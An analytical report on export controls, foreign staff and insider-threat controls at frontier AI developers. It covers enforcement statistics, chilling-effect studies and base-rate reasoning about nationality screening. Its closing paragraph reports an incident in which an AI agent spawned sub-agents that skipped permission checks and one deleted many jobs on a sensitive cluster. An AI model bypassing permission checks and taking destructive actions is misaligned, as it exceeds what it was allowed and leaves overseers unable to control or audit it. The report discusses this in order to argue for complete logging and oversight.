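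BIS officials said the national-security benefit of employing foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese staff would unlawfully pass the technology on. They expected companies to protect the technology for commercial reasons. Most public comments agreed, warning that a licence requirement would hurt recruitment and force companies to remove experienced employees from their work. BIS kept the exclusion. The inspector general did not challenge the decision, but asked how BIS knew companies' own controls worked.

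The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no programme to assess companies' controls, so the bureau didn't know whether they worked. BIS at first declined to write a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 it agreed to the inspector general's recommendation and planned more outreach to the companies. Outreach may help a careless company, but it won't show whether a company's controls work.

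The same audit found no errors in a sample of 76 approved licences for exports to China. The auditors checked whether officials had followed procedures such as confirming addresses and consulting other departments. The result is good evidence that BIS processes applications correctly, but not that the technology stayed where it was supposed to.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosures

BIS imposed $108 million in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. None of the cases in its annual report describes a release of technology to a foreign employee in the United States. The report lists 11 settlements under the export rules. Nine concerned physical goods, such as silicon wafers, solder, aircraft and machine parts. One concerned only false statements and poor records, and carried no fine.

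The remaining settlement involved the most serious leak of technology on the list. Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing chips, agreed to a $95 million penalty for supplying hardware, software and chip-design technology to a Chinese military university that was using another name. The penalty made up 88% of the year's total in civil penalties. The company itself made the sales, so checks on its foreign staff would have been irrelevant.

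BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions that year, many of them for smuggling guns. One man, Liming Li, was sentenced to 12 months and a day for possessing stolen trade secrets, in a case that BIS summarises as theft and export of technology to China. Research-security rules are meant to prevent cases like his, but prosecutors brought it under trade-secret law.

Companies can also report their own violations to BIS, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty. A BIS official said that reports of potentially serious violations rose by nearly 80% in 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, Compliance, Regulatory Efforts Reflect Expanded Role for BIS*. He credited a policy that increased the consequences of not reporting. The rise is therefore better evidence of a change in reporting than of a change in how often companies broke the rules. The figure also covers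 all exports.

No published breakdown separates deemed-export violations into late paperwork and actual releases of sensitive technology. The difference matters because a company breaks the rules both by forgetting to file an annual report on a licensed engineer and by letting an unlicensed engineer read controlled chip designs for a year. Only the second releases anything without permission, and even then the engineer may never tell anyone.

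### European figures

The European Union publishes totals for export-control violations, but not a separate total for those involving foreign staff. According to a 2026 European Commission report, member states reported 192 infringements in 2023 and 270 in 2024, a 41% increase, while penalties rose 18%, from 122 to 144. Some penalties may relate to violations from earlier years, so dividing penalties by infringements would not give a reliable penalty rate.

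These figures have the same weakness as the American ones. More companies may have broken the rules in 2024, or customs officers may have caught more of them, or governments may have become better at reporting. The number of staff working on the rules stayed about the same, so extra manpower is an unlikely explanation.

### How to read a low number of violations

The number of violations on record depends on how many people would leak without the rule, how many of them the rule stops, and how many of the rest the authorities catch. Three invented cases show how different situations can produce the same number.

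| Situation | Would leak without the rule | Stopped by the rule | Leak anyway | Share caught | On record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works | 100 | 95 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| Hardly anyone would leak | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 |
| The rule fails and nobody notices | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

An official who sees one violation a year can't tell from that number whether to keep, abolish or replace the rule. A similar problem arose in 2006, when GAO warned of possible export violations at universities without having found any. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) found the warning's negative tone somewhat surprising. GAO's concern was reasonable, because the State and Commerce departments had not fully assessed the risk, but its critics could fairly reply that a lack of evidence is a poor reason for more rules.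 The disagreement was still largely unresolved in 2022, when GAO's *Export Controls* again found that BIS had not fully assessed the risk at universities.

Better data could separate the three situations. Random inspections would show how often companies break the rule without being caught. Under the 2022 exclusion for chip technology, Chinese staff can see some advanced technology without a licence, while other technology still requires one. If BIS tracked leaks of both kinds of technology, it could compare them to estimate whether licences make any difference. It would have to account for advanced chips being a more tempting target, and it might need many years of data because so few leaks are known.

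AI developers could get part of the answer faster by asking trusted employees to try to copy dummy files out of company systems and counting how many attempts the security team catches. This would give them the detection rate that is missing from the government's records, although it would not show how many employees would steal if they could.

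## Surveys and migration data on deterred researchers

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that 87 of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who had worked in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. In the best-known survey of Chinese-American scientists, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. These findings can both be right because people think about leaving far more often than they leave. Studies that compare affected scientists with similar unaffected ones find a chilling effect, with losses of 2% to 15% depending on the outcome measured. Almost all of this evidence concerns universities, and none of it isolates the effect of security rules inside an AI company.

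### What scientists said and what they did

The 61% comes from *Caught in the crossfire* (PNAS, 2023), in which Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 university faculty members. Of those with federal grants, 45% said they would avoid applying for more. The paper also reported that 72% did not feel safe, but the 2022 preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire*, shows that this figure combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure.

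Chinese-American associations recruited the respondents, so nobody knows how many people saw the questionnaire and ignored it. Scientists who are afraid may be more likely to answer, which would inflate the results. If 200 of 1,000 scientists have thought about leaving, and 120 of them answer but only 80 of the other 800 do, the survey will show 60% when the true share is 20%. Xie and colleagues accept that their sampling probably exaggerates the effect.

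Other surveys have known response rates, including 32% for one from Michigan and 6.8% for one from Arizona. Despite its low response rate, the Arizona survey of 1,949 researchers at leading universities in 2021 is useful because it asked what people had done as well as how they felt. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites its results. Among scientists who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early. About 61% said one reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. If the 61% refers to those who had ended or suspended a collaboration, about one in ten of these scientists did so at least partly because of the initiative. That is a real loss, though the share is much smaller than the share who reported feeling afraid.

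Xie and colleagues also tracked departures through the institutions that scientists list on their papers. According to a brief from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of the scientists who left moved to China. The brief also notes that most China-born scientists in the United States intend to stay. The rise is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 1% of a group used to leave each year, a 75% rise would bring that to only 1.75%. Departures were also rising before 2018, so the China Initiative can't explain the whole increase.

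Publication records are a poor way to track researchers at AI companies. A scientist who leaves a university for a developer that keeps its research secret may stop publishing and drop out of the data, wherever she lives. The survey by Xie and colleagues doesn't fill this gap because it excluded respondents who worked in industry. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of foreign researchers at AI developers since. In its 2026 survey, the US-China Business Council asked companies about licence delays but did not ask researchers about their plans.

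Unlike academics, foreign staff at companies have no federal grants to avoid, but they could easily fear a mistaken accusation just as much, because security staff can read their messages and a manager can fire them, which can also end their right to stay in the country.

### Affected scientists compared with similar ones

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how fear affected research with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a similar group over the same years. If the two groups followed the same trend beforehand, the gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the effect. The estimate is wrong if something else affects only one of the groups at the same time.

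Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied American life scientists after NIH began its foreign-ties inquiries in 2018. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, followed students and scientists with Chinese names. Aghion and colleagues looked at researchers in China who had written papers with Americans.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Effect | Main weakness |
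|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with co-authors in China | 78,086 with foreign co-authors but none in China | 2% fewer papers; 10% fewer citations | Most of the later period falls in the pandemic |
| Flynn and colleagues, students | Doctoral students with Chinese names | Doctoral students with other names | 15% less likely to enter a US programme | The fall began in 2016, before the main rules |
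| Flynn and colleagues, graduates | US graduates with Chinese names | US graduates with other names | 4% less likely to take a first job in the US | Covers only people who post their CVs |
| Flynn and colleagues, scientists | 45,177 US-based scientists with Chinese names | 228,139 similar scientists with other names | 8–11% less output; 10% higher rate of giving up publishing | A move into industry can look like giving up |
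| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors | Researchers in China with European co-authors | 6% fewer citations; about 9% fewer papers in top journals | Combines every US measure of 2018 |

The two groups of life scientists already differed before the inquiries. Those with co-authors in China averaged 384 citations for each year's papers, compared with 114 for the others. Jia and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them more similar and got about the same result. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and remained when they left out papers about COVID-19. China's long travel restrictions could still have hurt scientists with partners there more than those with partners in Germany.

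The number of papers hardly changed, so most of the effect is in citations. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work became weaker or other scientists became reluctant to cite it. They found larger declines in fields where NIH funds more of the research, which suggests that the inquiries had some effect beyond that of the political mood. But scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than scientists elsewhere.

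Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. NIH had suspended funding for two of them, and one had almost entirely shut down their lab. Others had lost nothing directly but thought that any reporting mistake could bring intense scrutiny, so they felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. Some had changed research topics as a result. The rules still allowed the collaborations, so this was a chilling effect. Officials may have had good reason to stop a few of the lost collaborations, but the study can't separate these from the harmless ones.

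Flynn and colleagues think most of the damage they found came from perceived hostility and not from the rules. The declines began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the new limits on visas for Chinese graduate students. Scientists with no professional ties to China lost about as much output as those with such ties. Output also fell among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, who are likely to be American-born. Chinese student enrollment fell more steeply in Republican-leaning states than in Democratic-leaning ones.

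The decline also began too early to fit this explanation well. Students who began doctorates in autumn 2016 would normally have applied around the end of 2015, before Donald Trump had won a primary. Papers take even longer. Jia and colleagues allowed for the delay between research and publication by treating 2019 as the first affected year after an August 2018 announcement, but Flynn and colleagues found output falling from 2016. Part of the decline may therefore have causes other than the rules or the rhetoric. The two groups did follow similar trends before 2016, and randomly reassigning people to the groups almost never produced effects as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

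The sample came from CVs posted on ORCID, a website for academics, whose users publish more than other researchers do. The loss was largest among graduates of top-ranked universities, where it probably mattered most, at 5.7 percentage points compared with 3.5 for the whole group. The students did not go to Chinese universities more often. Many seem to have chosen other English-speaking countries, which is a loss to American laboratories but less of a gain for China than a return home would have been. Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese students stayed away from US doctoral programmes between 2016 and 2019. That figure is rough, since applying the 15% decline to their assumed intake of about 6,900 students a year gives closer to 4,100.

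The higher rate at which scientists stopped publishing is especially hard to interpret in AI, because developers were hiring heavily from universities in those years. A professor who took a well-paid job doing secret research would look the same in the data as one who left science out of fear.

The effect on Chinese research also matters, because some officials would regard a slowdown there as a success. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the American measures, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, rather than the actual 60,000. They put the loss across all Chinese publications at only about 4%, and the upward trend continued. A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect.

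One result supports the reasoning behind export controls on foreign staff. Losing an American co-author reduced the others' output by an estimated four times or so her proportional share of a four-author paper, as if each American co-author had been indispensable. By contrast, Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in output among researchers in China who had relied heavily on published American work without necessarily working with Americans. The two results fit the Commerce Department's view that know-how passes best between people who work side by side. But the papers were open science, so the loss of these partnerships protected few secrets.

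Overall technical research collaboration between the US and China has also fallen since its 2019 peak, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks such collaboration. The United States remains China's largest research partner. The peak came just after the launch of the China Initiative and just before the pandemic, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

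### The foreign-born share of AI researchers

Losing a few per cent of foreign researchers matters more in a field that recruits most of its leaders abroad. CSET estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. This broad group could include an American who took a master's degree at Oxford or a naturalised citizen who arrived as a baby. The share who are foreign persons under export law must be lower, because many of these researchers now have green cards or US passports.

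MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, used a narrower method, drawing a random sample of 186 papers, with 867 authors, from the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines each author's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. The margin of error is seven percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

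In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), 47% of top AI researchers were of Chinese origin, up from 29% in 2019. Researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of those at US institutions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives separate shares of 38% Chinese and 37% American, which add up to MacroPolo's 75%, so the 38% refers to top researchers working in the United States. The one-point difference is too small to be meaningful with this sample.

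Just Security instead describes the 38% as the share of all researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences with first degrees from China. The same claim appears on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a page on a website presented as the MacroPolo Archive. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% for what seems to be the same group. The home page also claims that only 11% of top China-educated researchers still work in China, which is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's finding that more of them were joining Chinese industry. The original 2022 figures are safer to use.

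Even the correct figure describes conference authors, not staff at frontier developers. A company that publishes little will have few people in the sample, however many Chinese researchers it employs.

### Chinese researchers who stayed and those who never came

Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors at American universities, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Ten of the others had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

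A 13% loss over six years is about 2% a year, close to the historical pattern. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* found that, through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called the country's success in keeping these researchers "honestly quite surprising".

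Because the sample is only 100 people, the true loss among researchers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The study also has no comparison group. A 13% loss would look worrying if only 5% of similar Indian or European researchers left in the same period, but good if 20% did. The study also leaves out people whom the political climate had already driven away before the 2019 conference.

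The evidence on new arrivals is less encouraging for the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 tracker doesn't include the share of Chinese-origin researchers who went abroad, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation.

| Top researchers at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin, as a share of all | 29% | 47% |
| At US institutions, as a share of all | 59% | 42% |
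| Chinese origin, as a share of those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| Chinese origin and at US institutions, as a share of all | 16% | 16% |
| At US institutions, as a share of those of Chinese origin | 55% | 34% |

The calculation gives 55% for 2019, close to the 56% that Sheehan and Zhuang report, so the method seems sound. By 2022, only about a third of top Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States. That group still made up 16% of all top researchers, and since NeurIPS had nearly doubled in size, their number had probably grown. The share working in the United States fell because far more researchers in China were now good enough to publish at NeurIPS, and most of them stayed in China.

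Some Chinese researchers may have stayed in China because American rules put them off, but the growth of AI there could have produced the same numbers alone. India offers a comparison because American research-security measures did not single it out. MacroPolo found that nearly all top Indian researchers went abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed in India in 2022. Growing opportunities at home, or the pandemic, could explain a good part of the change in both countries. Among students who had already trained in the United States, the comparison gives more support to the idea that American rules had an effect. Flynn and colleagues found that Indian graduates were at least as likely to stay in the United States as before, while Chinese graduates became slightly less likely to stay.

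### Visas, pay, recruitment and China's travel limits

Of the other possible causes, visa policy is the hardest to separate from research security, because some visa limits are security measures. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. Slow renewals then left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in refusals of student visas for Chinese applicants, so outright refusals probably don't explain the fall in enrolment, but the uncertainty may have been enough to cause it. Practices that no employer controls, such as customs officers' searches of phones and laptops, also created uncertainty.

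The pandemic makes every figure from 2020 on harder to interpret. In February 2020 the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and China restricted inbound travel the next month. In late 2025, daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level. A researcher who has not seen her parents for three years may move home for that reason alone.

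None of these studies measures pay, which probably mostly encourages researchers to stay. An engineer with a high salary and shares she would forfeit by resigning may resent being under suspicion and stay anyway. Of the 41 stayers in American companies, more than half worked at the seven largest technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. If pay is keeping such people there, the retention figures don't reflect some of the discontent that surveys record, and retention could drop quickly if Chinese companies offered comparable pay.

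China also recruits actively. Just Security mentions the state talent programme Qiming and Chinese efforts to attract top researchers with no ties to the country. Better jobs may matter more than official programmes. Five or ten years ago, China had few places where a researcher could work on the most advanced AI, but several Chinese companies now train frontier models.

Even a few returnees can matter. Two of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's study founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that some American start-ups now build on. Nobody has shown that suspicion drove him away, and he may have returned for the chance to build a company. But if security rules pushed out even one such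 person, the harm could outweigh the benefit of stopping several minor leaks.

China's own restrictions reduce movement in the other direction. Some top researchers at private Chinese AI companies have had to hand their passports to their employers because they may know state or commercial secrets. The first publicly reported case was at DeepSeek, and the practice had spread to other firms by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Chinese authorities have also warned leading AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would leak information or be detained by American officials.

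These limits came too late to explain why fewer Chinese researchers moved abroad between 2019 and 2022, but they will distort newer data, so analysts can't assume that American rules caused any fall in Chinese arrivals in 2026. The limits could even help the United States keep the Chinese researchers it already has, because those who take a job in Beijing may not be free to leave again.

The Next Web also reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but does not explain what the figure counts. The drop is much larger than any decline in the studies above and isn't limited to Chinese researchers, so it is a poor measure of the effect of rules aimed mainly at China.

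### Missing evidence on AI companies' own rules

The closest evidence on private companies comes from Sim and Hong (2025), whom Flynn and colleagues cite. They found that US-China tensions increased the effort of highly skilled Chinese immigrants at American private firms, perhaps partly because the immigrants feared losing their work visas. These employees could still be deterred from other things, such as contacting former colleagues in China or volunteering for a sensitive project. But the result is a reason not to assume that an 8% fall in academic papers implies an 8% fall in an AI developer's output.

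Companies have also added rules as political tension has grown. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley alongside the administration's immigration crackdown. A Chinese engineer who resigns might be reacting to the vetting questionnaire, the news or a colleague's joke, and an exit interview may not reveal which.

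Developers could separate these causes with records they already hold. Chinese citizens with green cards and Chinese citizens on work visas read the same news and face much the same suspicion, but the deemed-export rule applies only to those on visas. If a company tightened its export checks and only the visa holders began turning down offers or changing teams, the rule would be the likely reason. Visa holders also tend to have spent less time in the country and find it harder to change jobs, which could skew the comparison. Adding Indian employees, who face the same visa constraints but fewer licence requirements, would help correct for this.

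The June 2026 order was a rare chance to test the effect of an outright ban on foreign staff. Anthropic could compare how resignations, declined job offers and applications changed after the order among foreign researchers and among Americans. A comparison with other developers would be less informative, because their foreign staff had reason to fear a similar order. The order lasted 18 days, which may have been too short to change many careers.

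Resignation data would still leave out people who stay but avoid restricted work. If a Chinese engineer turns down a place on the chip-design team because she expects months of licence paperwork, the company loses her contribution there, and no migration dataset can record that loss. A developer could look for such cases in its internal transfer requests.

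## Nationality as a predictor of insider risk

Even if spies are more common among the citizens of one country, any one employee from that country is still unlikely to be a spy, because spies are rare in every group. No developer has published how many insiders it has found or how many of its staff come from each country, so the following example uses invented numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, including 1,500 citizens of one country. Five employees secretly work for that country's intelligence service, and four of them are among the 1,500. Citizens of that country are then about nine times as likely as other staff to be insiders (4 in 1,500, or 0.27%, compared with 1 in 3,500, or 0.03%). But 1,496 of the 1,500 are innocent, so accusing one of them at random would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

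Suppose the company examines the 1,500 more closely, using a check that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. It will flag about 78 people, only three of them insiders. The company then has to decide what to do with all 78 without knowing which three are insiders. It will also miss the insider who holds another passport, because it never checked him.

A second check on the 78 would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. If the first check flagged an engineer because her brother works for a state-owned bank at home, the second investigator will find the same brother. If the mistakes of the two checks were unrelated, the second would leave about six people, two or three of them insiders.

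A 5% error rate is also optimistic for any check of foreign contacts, because most of the 1,500 will have relatives in the country. At 50%, the company would flag about 750 innocent people to catch the same three insiders.

The table compares four ways of using the check, with the 80% and 5% rates unchanged.

| Who gets checked | Insiders among them | Insiders caught (average) | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
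|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| The 1,500 citizens of the country | 4 | 3.2 | 75 | 4% |
| The 50 people who can copy the weights | 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 25% |
| The 1,500, after the service has switched to other nationals | 1 | 0.8 | 75 | 1% |

The third row assumes that one spy is on the list of people who can copy the weights, because a spy who wants the weights will try to get access to them. In that case, the company would have only two or three innocent people to clear, few enough to investigate each case properly. If the five insiders had instead ended up in their jobs at random, the chance that any of them was on the list would be only about one in 20, and a flag would be no more reliable than in a check of the whole staff.

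Nationality adds little once the list is this short. If 15 of the 50 were citizens of the country, checking only those 15 would prevent fewer than two false alarms on average, and would leave a one-in-five chance that the spy was not among them.

In the last row, the foreign service has learned whom the company checks and has recruited other nationals instead, so only one of the five insiders is among the 1,500. The risk for that group is 0.07%, compared with 0.11% for everyone else, so choosing whom to check by nationality would lead the company to the lower-risk group. Checking everyone on the short list works equally well whatever the spy's nationality.

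Nobody knows whether the real ratio is nine, two or 30. Kim's prosecution data are not enough to calculate it because they don't include the number of Chinese citizens who worked at the companies that lost secrets. Profiling may also have affected whom prosecutors charged.

### The case for excluding a nationality

In January 2026, Senate intelligence committee chair Tom Cotton and 10 other Republican senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from all sites, information and technology at the national laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme (The Washington Times, 2026). The government had approved access to the laboratories for as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years, not counting permanent residents. The senators argued that such numbers can overwhelm the Energy Department's screeners, and that the screeners can't identify members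 of the Chinese Communist Party anyway. They wrote that even scientists with no apparent link to Beijing "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they have learned.

Mahmood (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI developers in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony to the House select committee on China. Mahmood works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He cited Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a 2025 investigation of Chinese espionage at Stanford. He concluded that Chinese researchers at American developers have little choice but to comply with Beijing's demands.

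Coercion is the best argument for exclusion, because it can make an honest employee steal long after the company vetted her. Exclusion works even if nobody detects the threat. In the invented example, it removes four of the five insiders.

It also removes 1,496 innocent people, or 374 for each insider. If losing an innocent researcher costs $1 million, exclusion pays for itself only when the average insider would otherwise do more than $374 million of damage. Training the most powerful models takes billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), so one stolen model could justify the policy by this calculation.

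Exclusion is harder to justify if the company has cheaper ways to stop the same thefts. If two-person approval and limits on data transfers would stop nine out of ten attempts, whoever made them, exclusion would prevent only a tenth as much damage. Each insider's planned theft would then have to be worth more than $3.7 billion for the policy to break even.

The foreign intelligence service may also find replacements, though probably fewer, because it can pay an American but can't easily threaten his parents. If it lost its four insiders and recruited two people of other nationalities, exclusion would have reduced the number of insiders by two, and 748 innocent people would have been excluded for each of those two.

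There is some evidence that China also recruits people who are not its citizens. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that more than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects funded by a Chinese organisation on behalf of China's state security service, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Some of these academics may be Chinese citizens, and taking research money is not the same as stealing secrets. But the CSIS list of espionage incidents also includes Americans whom Chinese officials recruited.

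Article 7 is limited evidence of insider risk. It applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help a company identify which of its Chinese employees an official has approached. It also doesn't show how often officials try to enforce it abroad. An official's power over an engineer in San Francisco depends mostly on her ties to China, and her passport is a poor indicator of those ties.

Mahmood's main example of a compromised insider was Linwei Ding, but a judge has since thrown out his espionage convictions. Unlike the export rules, a ban on Chinese citizens would have covered Ding, but not Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI.

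The national laboratories are also a poor model for a private company. The government can decide who enters its own buildings, but a developer that barred all Chinese citizens on its own initiative would have to defend the ban under discrimination law.

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) accepts much of the same evidence but draws a different conclusion about staff. Lohn, a researcher at CSET, told a congressional commission that China both tempts and coerces AI researchers to go there, and that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China. He recommended visas and a more welcoming climate for foreigners. At a House hearing in June 2026, some witnesses likewise cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

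### Jacob Coxon's claim

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. On a podcast some weeks later, he said he was "90% sure" that China already had spies at both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

Coxon offered no evidence for his claim. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called it very irresponsible, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese summary of a South China Morning Post story. The criticism is fair, because Coxon cast suspicion on many former colleagues without giving anyone a way to test what he said.

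According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), Coxon accused nobody by name, rejected stereotyping of Chinese people and did not want a witch hunt. When the host mentioned an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not think the man was a spy. He called for stricter vetting but said he was not an expert on security procedures. He expected the government to ban Chinese citizens eventually, which he found a little sad because they were his friends.

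Coxon could still be right. The two companies have thousands of employees and some of the most valuable secrets in the world, and a patient intelligence service would have started recruiting years ago. But someone who trains models is in a poor position to know, because counterintelligence staff have good reason to keep their suspicions to themselves. Coxon mentioned that colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke, and Mahmood quotes a similar joke from researchers at a frontier developer, but people would probably make such jokes whether or not there were spies. Coxon also said the companies do not run background checks on staff, while Anthropic says it vets strictly.

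Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is weak evidence against any individual. If each of the 1,500 citizens in the example had an independent 0.15% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them was a spy would be about 90% (1 − 0.9985^1,500 ≈ 0.9), but any given one would still be 99.85% likely not to be. Coxon's claim, if true, is therefore a good reason to design systems that a single dishonest employee can't defeat, but not to suspect anyone in particular.

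### Vetting by access and conduct

The Just Security article proposes screening staff more closely the more access they have, following the government's practice of grading its own jobs by potential harm. For access that needs no export licence, a person's contacts and conduct would decide the outcome of the screening. The article also recommends that the government publish clear criteria, so that companies do not have to infer its expectations from an order sent to one of them.

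The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force's draft standard also proposes graduated vetting. The task force is named after the highest of the five security levels that RAND, a research organisation, has defined for model weights.

The invented example is the best argument for this approach. When the company checked 50 people with access to the weights, it had two or three false alarms, compared with 75 when it checked everyone of one nationality. With numbers this small, it could interview each flagged person properly, have someone independent hear appeals, and repeat the checks regularly.

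Limiting access to a short list of people works for weights but not for research secrets. Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an important training method may take only a few sentences, or even one, to describe. Mahmood adds that many engineers, researchers and support staff need such knowledge to do their jobs. If 1,000 people in the example needed it and one was an insider, the check would produce about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 60 would be correct.

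Vetting by contacts can also turn into vetting by nationality. Suppose a review of foreign contacts flags half of the 15 citizens on the short list and 5% of the other 35 people. It will flag about nine people, seven or eight of them citizens of the country. If a flag means losing access, the result is close to a nationality rule. An interview about whether anyone has pressured the employee, and how the company could help, is a much smaller burden, and it might persuade her to report a threat she would otherwise hide.

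The senators' doubts about vetting apply here too. A shorter list keeps screeners from being overwhelmed, but a company is even less able than the government to detect concealed party membership, and a spy with no suspicious history would probably pass. Graded vetting therefore lowers the risk from the people with the most access, but the company still needs controls that work when vetting fails.

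### Controls that apply to everyone

Two-person approval limits what one dishonest employee can do. If two of the 50 people with access to the weights are spies and the system picks the second approver at random, one spy's request has a 1 in 49 chance of reaching the other. A spy acting alone has to deceive a colleague, which may be easy if approvers get dozens of requests a day and click through them.

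Logs mostly help after a theft, but small access lists leave fewer people for a foreign service to bribe or threaten. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends keeping the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, notes that RAND found many areas where developers could improve security immediately and others that needed much more investment over the longer term.

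RAND's scale ranks systems by the kind of attacker they can withstand. A company at the third level should be able to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insider threats, and the fifth level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third level, according to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited security assessments and two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story.

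Other evidence supports the rating. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic's August risk report also limits its weight protections to those against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown exploits, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating is therefore fairly well supported for Anthropic and less so for OpenAI. The Financial Times story did not rate Google, Meta or xAI. It also gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

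Anthropic's current protections are not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term its safety policy has defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. That includes the employees who could most easily copy a model. Yet thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic recommends, as a standard for the whole industry, that weights be safe from theft even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

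Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that since April it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Its August risk report lists ten controls on weights, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. According to rud.is, Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

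One incident in the August report shows why complete logging matters. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't recording gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record that would confirm this. A spy could have exploited the same gap, and so could a misbehaving AI system, to which nationality checks don't apply.

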